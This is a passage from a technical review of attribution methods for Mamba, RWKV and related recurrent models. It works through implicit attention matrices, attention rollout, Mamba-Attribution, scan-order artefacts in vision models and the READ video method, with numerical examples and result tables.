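The layer looks up the value that the state holds under a removal key $\hat\kappa_t$ and removes a fraction of it. The vector $a_t$ sets this fraction separately for each coordinate. The layer then writes the new value under a different key. The entries of the decay vector $w_t$ stay above about 0.545, so decay alone can remove at most about 45% of a coordinate in one step, and faster forgetting requires the removal key.

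RWKV-7 also complicates methods that chain the matrices of successive layers. From the second layer on, it mixes each token's value with the first layer's value for the same token. Part of what a deep layer's matrix moves between tokens therefore comes directly from the first layer. Attention rollout has a term for the skip connection but none for this path.

### Mamba-3 and rotating states

The weight formula given earlier for Mamba-3 left out its complex-valued state. *Mamba-3* proves that this state is equivalent to a real one whose coordinates rotate in pairs as they decay, by angles computed from the input. If $R_t$ is the rotation at step $t$, the query-key score in the weight becomes

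$$C_i\,R_i\cdots R_{j+1}\,\hat B_j ,$$

and the rest of the formula stays the same. Unlike the transitions of the delta rule, these rotations commute, so only the total angle between two tokens matters.

The paper uses the example of parity, the task of deciding whether a string of bits contains an even or odd number of 1s. A state of two numbers can solve it by rotating 180 degrees at each 1 and staying still at each 0. If the query and key match and nothing decays, the first token's weight on a later output is 1 when an even number of 1s has come after it and −1 when the number is odd. On synthetic tasks of this kind, Mamba-3 was nearly perfect, while Mamba-2 and a version of Mamba-3 without rotations did no better than guessing.

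The solution depends entirely on the sign. A heat map of absolute values, which Zimerman and colleagues also use, would show the same column of ones for every string.

Mamba-3 also adds learned biases to $B$ and $C$. When the score is expanded, one term contains only these biases, so it does not depend on the content of either token, though it still varies with the total rotation angle. A larger weight therefore does not always indicate a better match. In an optional variant, each head has $R$ inputs and $R$ outputs, which the paper shows is equivalent to $R^2$ ordinary recurrences, so a head with $R=4$ has 16 matrices.

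### Attribution tests and formulas without tests

Zimerman and colleagues tested attribution maps for only two of these architectures, Mamba and RWKV. They fine-tuned the last layers of a Mamba model, an RWKV model and the transformer BERT to classify IMDB film reviews as positive or negative, and computed the maps from an appended classification token. One test adds words to an empty review, starting with the most relevant, and the other removes words from the full review, starting with the least relevant. They report that RWKV's results were comparable to those of Mamba and BERT, and that including the gate consistently improved them. They show these results only as curves, without numbers.

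The paper concludes that its formulation can lead to state-of-the-art attribution for "an entire family of models". The RWKV evidence is too limited to support this, since it comes from one model and one dataset, with no competing attribution method for RWKV. The comparison with BERT is also hard to interpret, because the curves depend on how strongly each model reacts to missing words as well as on the quality of the maps. The ablation covers only the gate, so it doesn't show how much the missing token shift matters. The model tested may also be an earlier version than the RWKV-4 formula the paper derives, since the linked checkpoint is named "rwkv-2-pile-430m".

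For Griffin, they show heat maps of RecurrentGemma-2B on a 32-token prompt but no attribution scores. For RetNet and HGRN, they give only the algebra. Yang, Wang and colleagues did not test their suggestion about DeltaNet's matrix, and nobody appears to have published an attribution test of a delta-rule model since. The matrices for RWKV-7 and Mamba-3 can be derived from the recurrences in their papers, but the purpose of that work was to build better models, not to explain predictions.

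The table describes $\alpha$ before any output gate or output normalisation. When several channels share a matrix, adding a separate convolution for each value channel gives each channel its own whole-block matrix.

| Model | Form of decay | Sign of weights | Normalisation of rows | Matrices per layer | Attribution test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RWKV-4 | Fixed, one per channel | Positive | Sum to one | One per channel | IMDB reviews, version uncertain |
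| RWKV-5 | Fixed, one per key coordinate | Either | None | One per head | None found |
| RWKV-6 | From the input, one per key coordinate | Either | None | One per head | None found |
| Griffin | From the input, one per channel | Positive | Squares sum to less than one | One per channel | Heat maps only |
| HGRN | From the input, one per channel | Positive | None | One per channel | Algebra only |
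| RetNet | Fixed, one per head | Either | None | One per head | Algebra only |
| DeltaNet | Erasure along the current key | Either | None | One per head | Algebra only |
| Gated DeltaNet | Erasure, plus one decay per head | Either | None | One per head | Algebra only |
| Kimi Linear | Erasure, plus one decay per key coordinate | Either | None | One per head | Algebra only |
| RWKV-7 | Erasure along a separate key, plus one decay per key coordinate | Either | None | One per head | Algebra only |
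| Mamba-3 | One decay per head, with rotations | Either | None | One per head, or $R^2$ in the variant | Algebra only |

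## Combining thousands of matrices into one explanation

An explanation of a prediction usually has one score per token, but Mamba-1 has one matrix per channel in every layer. Mamba-2.8B therefore has 327,680 matrices for a single text. Reducing them to one map requires choosing how to combine the channels and the layers, and whether the map should depend on a particular prediction. Different choices can turn the same matrices into maps with different top-scoring tokens.

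### Combining channels

Ali and colleagues average the matrices over channels and keep the signs. If a token has a weight of 0.4 in one channel and −0.4 in another, the two average to zero, the same as for a token with zero weight in both. But if the token's value is 1 in both channels, they pass 0.4 and −0.4 to the output projection. The token then contributes nothing to a coordinate of the residual stream that adds the two channels, and 0.8 to one that subtracts the second from the first. The average is zero for both coordinates because it leaves out the projection.

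Averaging heads loses information in a transformer too, but softmax weights are positive, so they cannot cancel. The scan-only weights of Mamba-2 in its default form cannot cancel either, because they have the same sign in every head for a given pair of tokens. Cancellation affects Mamba-1, where the sign can differ between channels, and whole-block matrices, where the gate can flip the sign in some channels.

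Absolute values prevent the cancellation. So does the norm, the square root of the sum of the squared weights.

| Weights in the two channels | Mean | Mean of absolute values | Norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 and −0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.57 |
| 0.4 and 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.57 |
| 0.8 and 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

Neither alternative is clearly better than the mean. Both give the same score whether the channels reinforce or oppose each other, so a token whose effects cancel still looks important. The norm also gives higher scores to tokens whose weight is concentrated in a few channels. With all three methods, a channel whose values are nearly zero counts as much as any other. *LATIM* (Pitorro and Treviso, 2025) uses contribution vectors instead of averaged weights.

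### Attention rollout in transformers

The next step is to combine layers. In a deep layer, the vector at position 5 no longer represents only token 5, because earlier layers have mixed other tokens into it. A large weight on position 5 may therefore reflect information from token 2. Abnar and Zuidema (2020) introduced attention rollout in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* to trace such weights back to the input tokens.

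They start from the skip connection. If $W$ is a layer's attention matrix, averaged over heads, and $V$ holds the token vectors, the layer computes roughly $V+WV=(I+W)V$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. Each row of $I+W$ sums to two, so they halve it:

$$A=0.5\,W+0.5\,I .$$

They then treat the network as a graph in which $A_{ij}$ is the proportion of position $i$'s information that comes from position $j$ one layer below. The weight of a path through several layers is the product of the weights along it, and a token's total score is the sum over all paths. Matrix multiplication computes exactly this sum, so the rollout of $\Lambda$ layers is

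$$A^{(\Lambda)}\cdots A^{(2)}A^{(1)},$$

with the lowest layer on the right.

Abnar and Zuidema tested this on a six-layer transformer that predicts whether a missing verb is singular or plural. They replaced each word in turn with an "unknown" token and measured how much the probability of the correct answer changed. In the last layer, the rank correlation with these changes was 0.71 for rollout and 0.29 for the layer's own attention weights. Rollout's advantage was much smaller for a DistilBERT model that classified sentiment, where its correlation with input gradients was 0.13, compared with 0.09 for the attention weights.

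"Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers" describes a second method, attention flow, which treats the weights as pipe capacities and computes the maximum flow from a position to each input token. It was more reliable than rollout in the paper's experiments, but its computation time grows with the fourth power of the text length. It would also need non-negative weights, because a capacity cannot be negative.

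Abnar and Zuidema tested no models with a causal mask. They warn that with one, rollout favours the first tokens, because these receive credit from later positions but have few or no earlier positions to pass it to. Suppose three tokens attend equally to every token they can see. In each layer, token 3 gives tokens 1 and 2 the same weight, but after two layers its rollout scores for them are 0.32 and 0.24. Abnar and Zuidema recommend first correcting for the number of tokens each position can see. Mamba language models are causal, but the formula that Ali and colleagues use has no such correction.

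Even for transformers, rollout is an approximation. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) treats it as a description of how attention spreads information, not of how the hidden states change. The review *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026) objects that rollout assumes a linear flow and ignores nonlinear steps. It also says that rollout ignores residual paths, which is wrong because the identity matrix represents them.

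### The version for Mamba

Ali and colleagues replace the average over heads with an average over channels:

$$\tilde\alpha^{\lambda}=I+\frac1D\sum_{d=1}^{D}\alpha^{\lambda,d},$$

where $\alpha^{\lambda,d}$ is the scan-only matrix of channel $d$ in layer $\lambda$. They multiply these matrices over all layers. For an image classifier, they take the row that belongs to the classification token, an extra token from which the model reads its prediction. This row has one score per image patch, and they arrange the scores in a grid and enlarge it to the size of the picture. In models that scan in two directions, they add the two matrices of each channel first.

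They write the product from left to right as layer 1 to layer $\Lambda$. If layer 1 is the layer nearest the input, this is the reverse of Abnar and Zuidema's order. The difference may only be in the numbering, because the transformer paper whose method they adapt numbers its layers from the output backwards. But code has to use the right order. If layer 1 moves information only from token 1 to token 2, and layer 2 only from token 2 to token 3, then information from token 1 reaches token 3, but multiplying the matrices in the wrong order gives token 1 a score of zero in row 3.

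Averaging before multiplying can also lose paths. Suppose one channel has a weight of 0.4 in both of those steps and another has −0.4 in both. If the channels do not mix between layers, each passes on 0.16 of token 1's value, since the two negative weights multiply to a positive one. But the averaged weights are zero in both layers, so the rollout contains no path from token 1 to token 3.

### Two layers of the three-token example

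Take the three-token matrix from the unrolled scan, treat it as the average over channels, and use it in two identical layers. The rollout is

$$\begin{pmatrix}2&0&0\\0.5&2&0\\0.4&-0.8&1\end{pmatrix}^2=\begin{pmatrix}4&0&0\\2&4&0\\0.8&-2.4&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Token 1's score in the last row comes from three routes. Its information can stay at position 1 in the first layer and move to position 3 in the second, which gives $2\times0.4=0.8$. It can go through position 2, which gives $0.5\times(-0.8)=-0.4$. Or it can move to position 3 in the first layer and stay there in the second, which gives $0.4\times1=0.4$. The total is 0.8.

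With absolute values, the route through position 2 counts as 0.4 instead of −0.4, and the last row becomes (1.6, 2.4, 1). This doubles token 1's score and moves token 2 from the lowest score to the highest.

In this small model, the signed rollout reproduces the output exactly. For the inputs 2, 1 and 3, the two layers produce 2.2 at token 3, and $0.8\times2-2.4\times1+1\times3=2.2$. The match is exact because the model has a single channel and nothing between its layers except the skip connection. A real Mamba model has thousands of channels, with projections and normalisation between layers, so the signed rollout of its averaged matrices is no longer exact. The rollout with absolute values is inexact even in the small model, because it measures how much passes along all the routes, including amounts that later cancel.

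### Why the scores are not shares

Abnar and Zuidema can describe a weight as a proportion because each row of $A$ is non-negative and sums to one. The product of two such matrices has the same properties, so rollout scores remain proportions at any depth. If token 1 scores 0.3, the method attributes 30% of the position's content to it.

Mamba's matrices have neither property. In the example, the signed scores in the last row sum to −0.6, so dividing token 1's score by the total would give it a share of −133%. Taking absolute values makes shares possible, but the shares depend on when the rescaling happens. Dividing (1.6, 2.4, 1) by its total gives 0.32, 0.48 and 0.20, while rescaling every row to sum to one in each layer, as Abnar and Zuidema do, gives about 0.34, 0.46 and 0.21.

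For softmax attention, this timing makes no difference. Every row of $I+W$ sums to two, so leaving out the factor of 0.5 only multiplies the final map by a constant. In Mamba, the row sums differ between tokens and layers, so a route through a position with a large row sum counts for more. Ali and colleagues' formula does not correct for this.

The size of the channel average also matters, because when it is small, multiplying the layers gives much the same ranking as adding them up. Suppose a model has 24 layers and the absolute weights in every row of the average add up to only 0.01. Routes with one step between tokens then have a total weight of at most about 0.24, and routes with two steps at most 0.03. Cancellation between channels makes the average smaller, so it brings rollout closer to a simple sum of the layers.

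Ali and colleagues also test a simpler method, averaging the maps over layers, which they call raw attention. They report that it worked best of the ways they tried to use the raw scores. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, object that in transformers this averaging blurs the signal and ignores the different roles of early and late layers.

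### Maps for a particular class

Rollout gives one map per input, regardless of the class being explained, so for a picture of a dog and a cat, the map for "dog" is the same as the map for "cat". Chefer and colleagues make this objection and add that rollout does not separate evidence for a class from evidence against it. Their method, usually called transformer attribution, weights each attention matrix by its effect on a chosen class.

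The method uses two numbers for every entry of every head's attention matrix. One is the gradient, which measures how much the score of the chosen class would change if that entry changed slightly. The other is a score from layer-wise relevance propagation. Here, the propagation starts with a relevance of 1 for the class and at each step divides an output's relevance among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed.

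Skip connections make this division unstable. If a skip connection adds 100 and −99 to get 1, a proportional split gives the two branches relevances of 100 and −99, which still total 1 but are individually far larger. Chefer and colleagues therefore rescale the branches by the size of their totals, which gives about 0.503 and 0.497 here. They apply the same correction to the matrix products inside attention, where the proportional split does not preserve the total.

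They then combine the two numbers in each layer:

$$\bar A=I+\operatorname*{mean}_h\big(\nabla A^{h}\odot R^{h}\big)^{+} .$$

Here $A^h$ is the attention matrix of head $h$, $\nabla A^h$ is its gradient, and $R^h$ is its relevance. The symbol $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, and the plus sign replaces negative numbers with zero before the average over heads. Multiplying the $\bar A$ matrices across the layers gives the final map. Since every entry of $\bar A$ is non-negative, evidence from different routes cannot cancel, but the rows still do not sum to one.

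### Mamba-Attribution

Ali and colleagues' version for Mamba uses

$$\tilde\beta^{\lambda}=I+\Big(\operatorname*{mean}_d\nabla\hat y'^{\,\lambda,d}\odot\operatorname*{mean}_d\alpha^{\lambda,d}\Big)^{+},$$

where $\hat y'$ is the output of the whole Mamba block before the skip connection. They state two changes from the transformer method. They take the gradient at the block's output instead of at each matrix, so that it covers both the scan and the gate. And they replace the relevance scores with the implicit attention matrices themselves, because they found that this gave better maps. The second reason is purely empirical, and the first does not quite fit the formula.

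The gradient at a block's output depends on what the rest of the model does with that output. It passes back through the gates of later blocks, but not through the block's own gate. A gradient at the matrix would include that gate. In one channel, the gated output at token $i$ is $g_i\sum_j\alpha_{ij}x_j$. If $G_i$ is the gradient of the class score with respect to this output, then the gradient with respect to $\alpha_{ij}$ is $G_i\,g_i\,x_j$. Multiplying it by the weight gives

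$$G_i\,g_i\,\alpha_{ij}\,x_j ,$$

which is token $j$'s first-order contribution to the class score through that channel, with the gate values held fixed. Mamba-Attribution with the scan-only matrix leaves out both $g_i$ and $x_j$. Zimerman and colleagues apply the same procedure to the whole-block matrix, which restores the gate but not the token's value.

Mamba-Attribution also differs from Chefer and colleagues' transformer method in two ways because of when it averages. First, it averages weights and gradients across channels before multiplying them. Suppose two channels have weights of 0.4 and −0.4 and gradients of 1 and −1. Both channels support the class, and multiplying within each channel before averaging gives 0.4, but Mamba-Attribution gives zero because the average weight and average gradient are both zero. Second, it discards negative numbers only after averaging, whereas the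 transformer method discards them in each head. If two heads have products of 0.4 and −0.4, the transformer method gives 0.2, but averaging first would give zero.

The formula also leaves open how to multiply the gradient by the matrix. After averaging over channels, the gradient has one number per token, while the matrix has one per pair of tokens. The gradient belongs to the token that receives the information, so the natural choice is to multiply row $i$ by the gradient at token $i$. Multiplying the columns instead would fail in the last layer of a model that classifies from one token. Only that token's output has a non-zero gradient there, so every image patch would get a score of zero.

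In the two-layer example, the method gives a different explanation for each class. Suppose the score of class P is the final value at token 3 and the score of class Q is the negative of that value. For class P, the gradient in the upper layer is 1 at token 3 and zero elsewhere. In the lower layer it is (0.4, −0.8, 1), because a change at each position reaches token 3 with these weights. Multiplying the rows and discarding the negative entries gives a last row of (0.96, 0, 1) for class P and (0.32, 2.24, 1) for class Q.

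| Method | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over layers, with signs | 0.4 | −0.8 | 0 |
| Rollout, with signs | 0.8 | −2.4 | 1 |
| Rollout, absolute values | 1.6 | 2.4 | 1 |
| Rollout, absolute values, rows rescaled in each layer | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Mamba-Attribution, class P | 0.96 | 0 | 1 |
| Mamba-Attribution, class Q | 0.32 | 2.24 | 1 |

For the inputs 2, 1 and 3, the map for class P is sensible. Token 1 adds 1.6 to the class score, and token 2, which the map gives zero, subtracts 2.4. But if token 2's value were −1 instead of 1 and the matrices stayed the same, it would add 2.4 to the score and the map would still give it zero.

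Token 1's score of 0.32 for class Q comes from the route through position 2, whose true weight for that class is 0.4. The method multiplies this route's weight by 0.8 twice, once in the upper layer's matrix and once in the lower layer's gradient, which already includes the upper layer. Chefer and colleagues' method also combines lower-layer gradients with a product over the layers above, so it can count an upper layer twice too. The scores of lower-layer routes are therefore useful at best for ranking tokens, and their sizes have no direct interpretation.

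### What to report with a map

Each of these choices can change how the tokens rank, so the name "Mamba rollout" does not specify a single map. Ali et al. and Zimerman et al. both report raw attention, rollout and attribution for the same small Vision Mamba, but they use different matrices and their scores differ substantially. Reproducing a map requires the following settings.

| Setting | What to state |
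|---|---|
| Model | The exact weights, and how the input was prepared |
| Matrix | Scan-only or whole-block, and whether it includes the learned shortcut |
| Channels | Mean, absolute values or norm, and whether absolute values come before or after averaging |
| Scan directions | How the matrices of the directions were combined |
| Layers | Which layers, in what order, by sum or product, with or without the identity and row rescaling |
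| Target | The class, the score whose gradient was used, and where in the block it was taken |
| Gradient | Whether it multiplies rows or columns, and when negative numbers were discarded |
| Output | The row that was read, and any rescaling or enlargement afterwards |

The correct row to read depends on where the model places its classification token. Ali and colleagues' derivation puts the token at the end of the sequence for simplicity, but their code repository links to a version of Vision Mamba with the token in the middle. Someone who follows the derivation and reads the last row of that model's matrix would get a map for an image patch at the edge of the picture. The repository also lists two versions of the small model, with accuracies of 80.5% and 81.6%, but links both to the same download page, so the model's name alone does not identify the weights.

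## Maps for images and video scanned in several directions

Unlike the tokens of a text, the patches of an image have no natural order, but a Mamba model has to arrange them in a sequence before scanning them. In a single scan, each patch receives information only from the patches before it, which Han and colleagues consider a poor fit for images. Vision models therefore scan the same patches several times in different orders. Each scan has its own implicit attention matrix, so a map of the layer has to merge these matrices. The scan orders also create patterns in the map that are unrelated to the image's content.

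### From patches to sequences

*Vision Mamba* (Zhu, Liao and colleagues, 2024) divides an image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels. An image of 224 by 224 pixels becomes a 14-by-14 grid, which the model reads row by row as a sequence of 196 patches. The model adds a learned position vector to each patch and inserts a classification token. Every block then scans the sequence forwards and backwards. The two scans share the input projection and the gate, but each has its own convolution, step sizes, $B$ and $C$. The block gates both outputs and adds them.

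The backward scan helps most when every patch needs its own label. In a comparison without a classification token, adding a backward scan with its own convolution raised ImageNet accuracy only from 73.2% to 73.9%. On ADE20K, a dataset for labelling image regions, it raised mIoU from 32.3% to 35.9%.

*VMamba* (2024) introduced a model that scans the grid four times, row by row and column by column, each forwards and backwards. A separate selective recurrence processes each sequence, and the model returns the outputs to their places in the grid and merges them.

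The final version of VMamba also differs from Vision Mamba in ways that change its matrices:

- It has no multiplicative gate, so the factor $W'$ drops out of the whole-block matrix.
- Its state size is 1, reduced from 16 for speed. Within one scan of one channel, all later patches therefore weight the earlier ones in the same proportions.
- Its grid shrinks from 56 by 56 to 7 by 7 over four stages. Attention rollout cannot multiply matrices of different sizes, so it needs an extra matrix for each reduction.
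- It has no classification token, so no single row contains the explanation of a prediction.

### Merging the scans

Let $x$ list one channel's values in ordinary row order. For each scan $s$, let $P_s$ be the permutation matrix that rearranges the patches into the order of that scan. The scan's output is then $\alpha^{(s)}P_sx$, still in scan order, and multiplying by the transpose of $P_s$ puts it back in row order. If the layer adds the outputs of its scans, its matrix is

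$$\alpha=\sum_s P_s^{\top}\alpha^{(s)}P_s .$$

The weight of patch $j$ in the output at patch $i$ is a sum over the scans, where each scan contributes the weight for the two patches' positions in that scan. Ali and colleagues use the two-scan version of this rule for Vision Mamba.

The permutation must apply to both rows and columns. Each $\alpha^{(s)}$ is lower-triangular in its own scan order, and the matrix for a reversed scan becomes upper-triangular when it is permuted back to row-major order. If the merged matrix for Vision Mamba is still lower-triangular, the code has skipped this step.

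For the whole-block matrix, the convolution and activation belong inside the sum because each direction has its own. With $f$ for the forward scan, $b$ for the backward scan and $P$ for the reversal, Vision Mamba's matrix is

$$H=W'\big(\alpha_fZ_fM_f+P^{\top}\alpha_bZ_bM_bP\big).$$

The backward convolution mixes each patch with the patches that follow it in row order, not the ones before it.

Adding the matrices can hide information in VMamba but hardly in Vision Mamba. In Vision Mamba, a patch receives information from earlier patches only through the forward scan and from later ones only through the backward scan, so weights can cancel only on the diagonal. In VMamba, a patch receives information from any other patch through one row scan and one column scan. If their weights are 0.4 and −0.4, the merged weight is zero, which is correct for the layer's output but does not show that both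 scans carried information from the patch. *MambaLIFT* (Kakati and Puhan, 2026), an attribution method for VMamba, keeps the contributions of the scan directions separate for part of the calculation.

### A 2-by-2 grid

A grid of four patches is enough to show the effect of scan order alone. Let every decay be 0.5 and every query-key score be 1, so that the weights don't depend on the patches' content. A patch $n$ steps before another in a scan then has weight $0.5^n$ in the other's output.

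The forward row scan visits top left, top right, bottom left, then bottom right. The forward column scan visits top left, bottom left, top right, then bottom right. The other two scans reverse these orders. Information flows from one patch to another in one of the two row scans and one of the two column scans, so the merged weight for that pair is the sum of two terms.

| Pair of patches | Steps apart in row scans | Steps apart in column scans | Merged weight |
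|---|---|---|---|
| Top right and bottom left | 1 | 1 | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 |
| Top left and top right | 1 | 2 | 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75 |
| Top left and bottom left | 2 | 1 | 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75 |
| Top left and bottom right | 3 | 3 | 0.125 + 0.125 = 0.25 |

The bottom two patches and the right-hand two also get 0.75. The weights are the same in both directions, and each patch has a weight of 4 on itself because each of the four scans contributes 1.

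The two diagonals are equally long in the picture, but the one between the top-right and bottom-left patches has four times the weight of the other, and more weight than pairs of patches that share an edge. This is because a scan jumps from the end of one row or column to the start of the next, and in this grid both row and column scans jump between these two corners. A heat map with this pattern might look as if the model had linked two parts of an object, although the pattern doesn't depend on the picture.

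The pattern is weaker in larger grids but persists. In a 14-by-14 grid with a decay of 0.9, patches that share an edge get a merged weight of about 1.13. The last patch of a row and the first patch of the next row get 0.90, although they are on opposite sides of the picture. Diagonal neighbours get 0.51 if the line between them slopes the same way as the favoured diagonal of the small grid, and 0.41 if it slopes the other way.

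Scanning only by rows puts horizontal neighbours much closer together in the sequence than vertical ones. In Vision Mamba, a patch is 1 step from its right-hand neighbour and 14 steps from the patch below it. With a decay of 0.9 per step, the corresponding weights are 0.90 and 0.23. A model can learn to counteract this difference through its step sizes and query-key scores.

*2DMamba* (2024), a model for very large microscope images, runs the recurrence along each row and then down each column of the result. Information from a patch travels along its own row to the target patch's column and then straight down. In a 3-by-3 grid, the first patch's contribution decays four times before it reaches the last patch, instead of eight times in a single row-by-row scan. With a decay of 0.5, 6.3% of the contribution remains instead of 0.4%. But this scan moves only right and down, so in the 2-by-2 grid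 the top-right and bottom-left patches, which have the largest merged weight in VMamba, exchange nothing in a single layer.

Han and colleagues think the decay helps a vision model by favouring nearby patches and making the output depend on order. They also found that suitable position encodings could replace it, and their linear-attention model without the decay outperformed several vision Mamba models. Image recognition therefore does not require the dependence on scan order, which comes from a particular model design.

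### Where the classification token sits

Trained models show position effects too. Ali and colleagues took two versions of Vision Mamba with the classification token in different places and averaged the weights in that token's row over the entire test set. In both versions, patches near the token had more weight. The token is in the middle of the sequence in one version. In the other, it is last according to the paper's text but first according to the figure caption. First is more likely, since Zhu and colleagues tested tokens at the start, at both ends and in the middle, but not at the end alone.

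Decay explains why the region moves with the token, although the two versions are separately trained models and may differ in other ways. Objects in ImageNet tend to be near the centre of the picture, which alone could give central patches more weight on average but cannot explain the movement.

A token in the middle of the sequence is also closer in the scan to the edges of the picture than to its centre. With 196 patches in rows of 14, the token comes between the last patch of row 7, at the right edge, and the first patch of row 8, at the left edge. The nearest of the four central patches are seven steps away. With a constant decay of 0.9 per step, an edge patch next to the token would have a weight of 0.90 and a central patch at most 0.48. Decay alone would therefore favour the middle rows, especially the right end of row 7 and the left end of row 8.

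The classification token's position also affects accuracy. In the comparison by Zhu and colleagues, a token in the middle reached 76.1%, a token at the start 75.2%, tokens at both ends 74.3%, and averaging all the patches without a token 73.9%. They attribute the middle token's result to the recurrence and to the central position of objects in ImageNet. Moving the token to the middle also halves the distance to the farthest patch, from 196 steps to 98, which could help wherever the object is. These results suggest that the position effect is a property of the models as well as the maps. Ali and colleagues suggest a classification token outside the sequence.

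Decay cannot explain every regular pattern. In maps of individual Vision Mamba layers, Ali and colleagues saw bands one row-length away from the diagonal, which means patches put weight on the patches directly above or below them. If all query-key scores and step sizes in a scan were equal, weights could only fall with distance, so a second peak one row away, at 14 steps, must come from differences in the scores or step sizes. The model has learned something about the two-dimensional grid, perhaps with the help of its position vectors.

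### READ: following a video prediction back through the scan

Video produces much longer sequences. VideoMamba, a video classifier with forward and backward scans, represents a clip of 16 frames as 3,136 patches and a classification token. The token comes first, followed by the patches frame by frame, so it receives nothing from them in the forward scan. In the backward scan, it comes last, right after the patches of the first frame.

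*READ* (Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues, 2026) uses this arrangement to explain the model's predictions. Storing all the implicit attention matrices would take 56 GB for one block and 1.3 TB for the whole model. *READ* avoids this by computing only the classification token's row of the backward scan, since the classifier uses only that token.

If $i$ is the token's position in this scan, the scan's output there is a sum of terms $\alpha_{ip}x_p$, one for each patch position $p$. This sum is exact apart from the learned shortcut, which READ ignores. READ then multiplies each term by the gate at the token, $g$, and by a number $G$ that measures how strongly the channel affects the chosen class. Adding up the channels $d$ and the blocks $\lambda$ gives the patch's score:

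$$\phi_p=\sum_{\lambda}\sum_d G^{\lambda,d}\,g^{\lambda,d}\,\alpha^{\lambda,d}_{ip}\,x^{\lambda,d}_p .$$

These are the four factors of a token's first-order contribution to a class score. Unlike Mamba-Attribution, READ keeps all four and multiplies them within each channel.

#### Choosing the class direction

To obtain $G$, READ passes each channel through the output projection and compares the result with a direction in the residual stream. The model normalises the stream before the classifier, so the stream's length doesn't affect the prediction. If the direction is the classifier's weight vector for the class, the comparison can therefore give a nonzero value for a contribution that doesn't change the class score. For example, if the stream is (3, 4) and the weight vector is (1, 0), a contribution of (3, 4) only doubles the stream's length and leaves the score unchanged, but its product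 with the weight vector is 3.

Trędowicz and colleagues therefore remove the part of the weight vector that lies along the stream, which is 32% to 44% of the vector's length in the models they measured. Because the stream changes direction as blocks add to it, they average the result over the path from the stream before a block to the stream after it. Averaging matters most in early layers, since the first block moves the stream by 97% of its length and the median block by 24%. On Kinetics-400, a dataset of human actions, using the resulting direction instead of the plain weight vector raised their score for ranking patches from 0.396 to 0.433.

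#### Correcting for the convolution

The convolution mixes neighbouring patches at each scan position, so READ divides the credit at each position among those patches in proportion to the absolute values of the filter's weights. This moves credit by an average of 1.16 patches over the 24 blocks of the small VideoMamba model.

This correction differs from the convolution factor in the whole-block matrix. In the earlier example with filter weights of 1 and 0.5, the contributions of 0.8 and −0.8 from positions 1 and 2 both came from token 1 and cancelled. READ's shares of two thirds and one third would give about 0.27 to token 1 and −0.53 to token 2, even though token 2's value is zero.

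Trędowicz and colleagues also tried keeping the signs of the filter weights, which made the map worse than a random one. Their variant multiplied the signed weights by credit that already contained the mixed values, whereas the whole-block matrix multiplies them by each token's own value, so this result is not evidence against the whole-block matrix.

#### The step between blocks

READ's largest approximation is in how it combines blocks. It adds up what each block writes directly to the classification token and treats the rest of the network as passing this on unchanged. In a later block, the vector at a patch position also contains information from other patches, but READ attributes the whole contribution to that position.

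In the two-layer example from the discussion of rollout, the exact contributions of the three tokens to the output of 2.2 are 1.6, −2.4 and 3. Summing token 3's original value and what each layer adds to it gives contributions of 2.4, −3.2 and 3. The total is still 2.2, but this method assigns token 2 an effect of −0.8 that token 1 had through position 2.

READ also treats the gate as fixed, and Trędowicz and colleagues tested this choice by running one clip through the model with the gate values of another. The model then predicted the other clip's class for 88% of pairs on Something-Something v2, a dataset of hand movements with objects, and 92% on Kinetics-400. When they transplanted the step sizes, $B$ and $C$ instead, the model did so for at most 2%. They take this as support for READ, which keeps the gate in its calculation. But the result also suggests a gap, because READ, like the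 whole-block matrix, gives patches no credit for changing the gate.

### How READ compares with other methods

Trędowicz and colleagues tested READ on VideoMamba models of three sizes. To measure faithfulness, they added the highest-ranked parts of a clip to a blank one and, separately, removed them from the full clip. The score is the area under the class-probability curve for adding parts minus the area under the curve for removing them, so higher is better. The temporal test ranks whole frames, and the spatial test ranks patches within each frame. The results for the small model follow.

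| Dataset | Temporal, READ | Temporal, MambaLRP | Spatial, READ | Spatial, MambaLRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Something-Something v2 | 0.154 | 0.184 | 0.364 | 0.451 |
| Kinetics-400 | 0.144 | 0.139 | 0.433 | 0.536 |
| COIN (instructional videos) | 0.298 | 0.253 | 0.467 | 0.564 |

READ is better at finding the important frames on COIN and slightly better on Kinetics-400, while MambaLRP is better at finding the important patches on all three datasets. With the smallest model, however, MambaLRP is also better at finding the important frames on all three. READ's approximation between blocks might explain part of the pattern. If information mostly moves between patches of the same frame, crediting the wrong patch harms the ranking of patches but not the ranking of frames. Trędowicz and colleagues did not test this.

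COIN also marks when each step of a procedure takes place. READ's highest-ranked frame fell within the marked step in 53% to 59% of clips, depending on the model, 6 to 9 percentage points more than random frames did. MambaLRP reached 47% to 50%. This comparison uses human annotations, so it measures plausibility. It covers only part of the dataset because most of the original videos are no longer available.

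The paper calls READ parameter-free, but the method has several hand-chosen constants. It keeps only the 96 most heavily weighted channels in each block and reduces a patch's score when its contributions have opposite signs. If they are 0.6 and −0.4, for example, the sum of 0.2 shrinks to 0.008. The post-processing as a whole raised temporal faithfulness from 0.128 to 0.144 on Kinetics-400 but lowered it from 0.174 to 0.154 on Something-Something v2.

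READ's clearest advantage is its low memory use. For the medium model, a version that processes one block at a time needs 0.06 GB beyond an ordinary prediction, while a fast version of MambaLRP needs 7.01 GB. They take about the same time, 172 milliseconds for READ and 143 for MambaLRP. Trędowicz and colleagues left out Ali and colleagues' method because of its memory needs, so they don't directly compare READ with Mamba-Attribution.

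### Does the first-frame preference belong to the model or the method?

Attribution methods for VideoMamba often rank the first frame highest. Trędowicz and colleagues counted how often this happened with the small model on 300 Kinetics-400 clips. If every frame were equally likely to rank highest, the rate would be 6.2%. The table also gives each method's temporal faithfulness on the same dataset. Layer-CAM combines a layer's activations with gradients, and Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a reference input to the real one.

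| Method | First frame ranked highest | Temporal faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Layer-CAM | 86.7% | 0.049 |
| MambaLRP | 67.0% | 0.139 |
| READ | 28.0% | 0.144 |
| Integrated Gradients | 14.7% | 0.074 |

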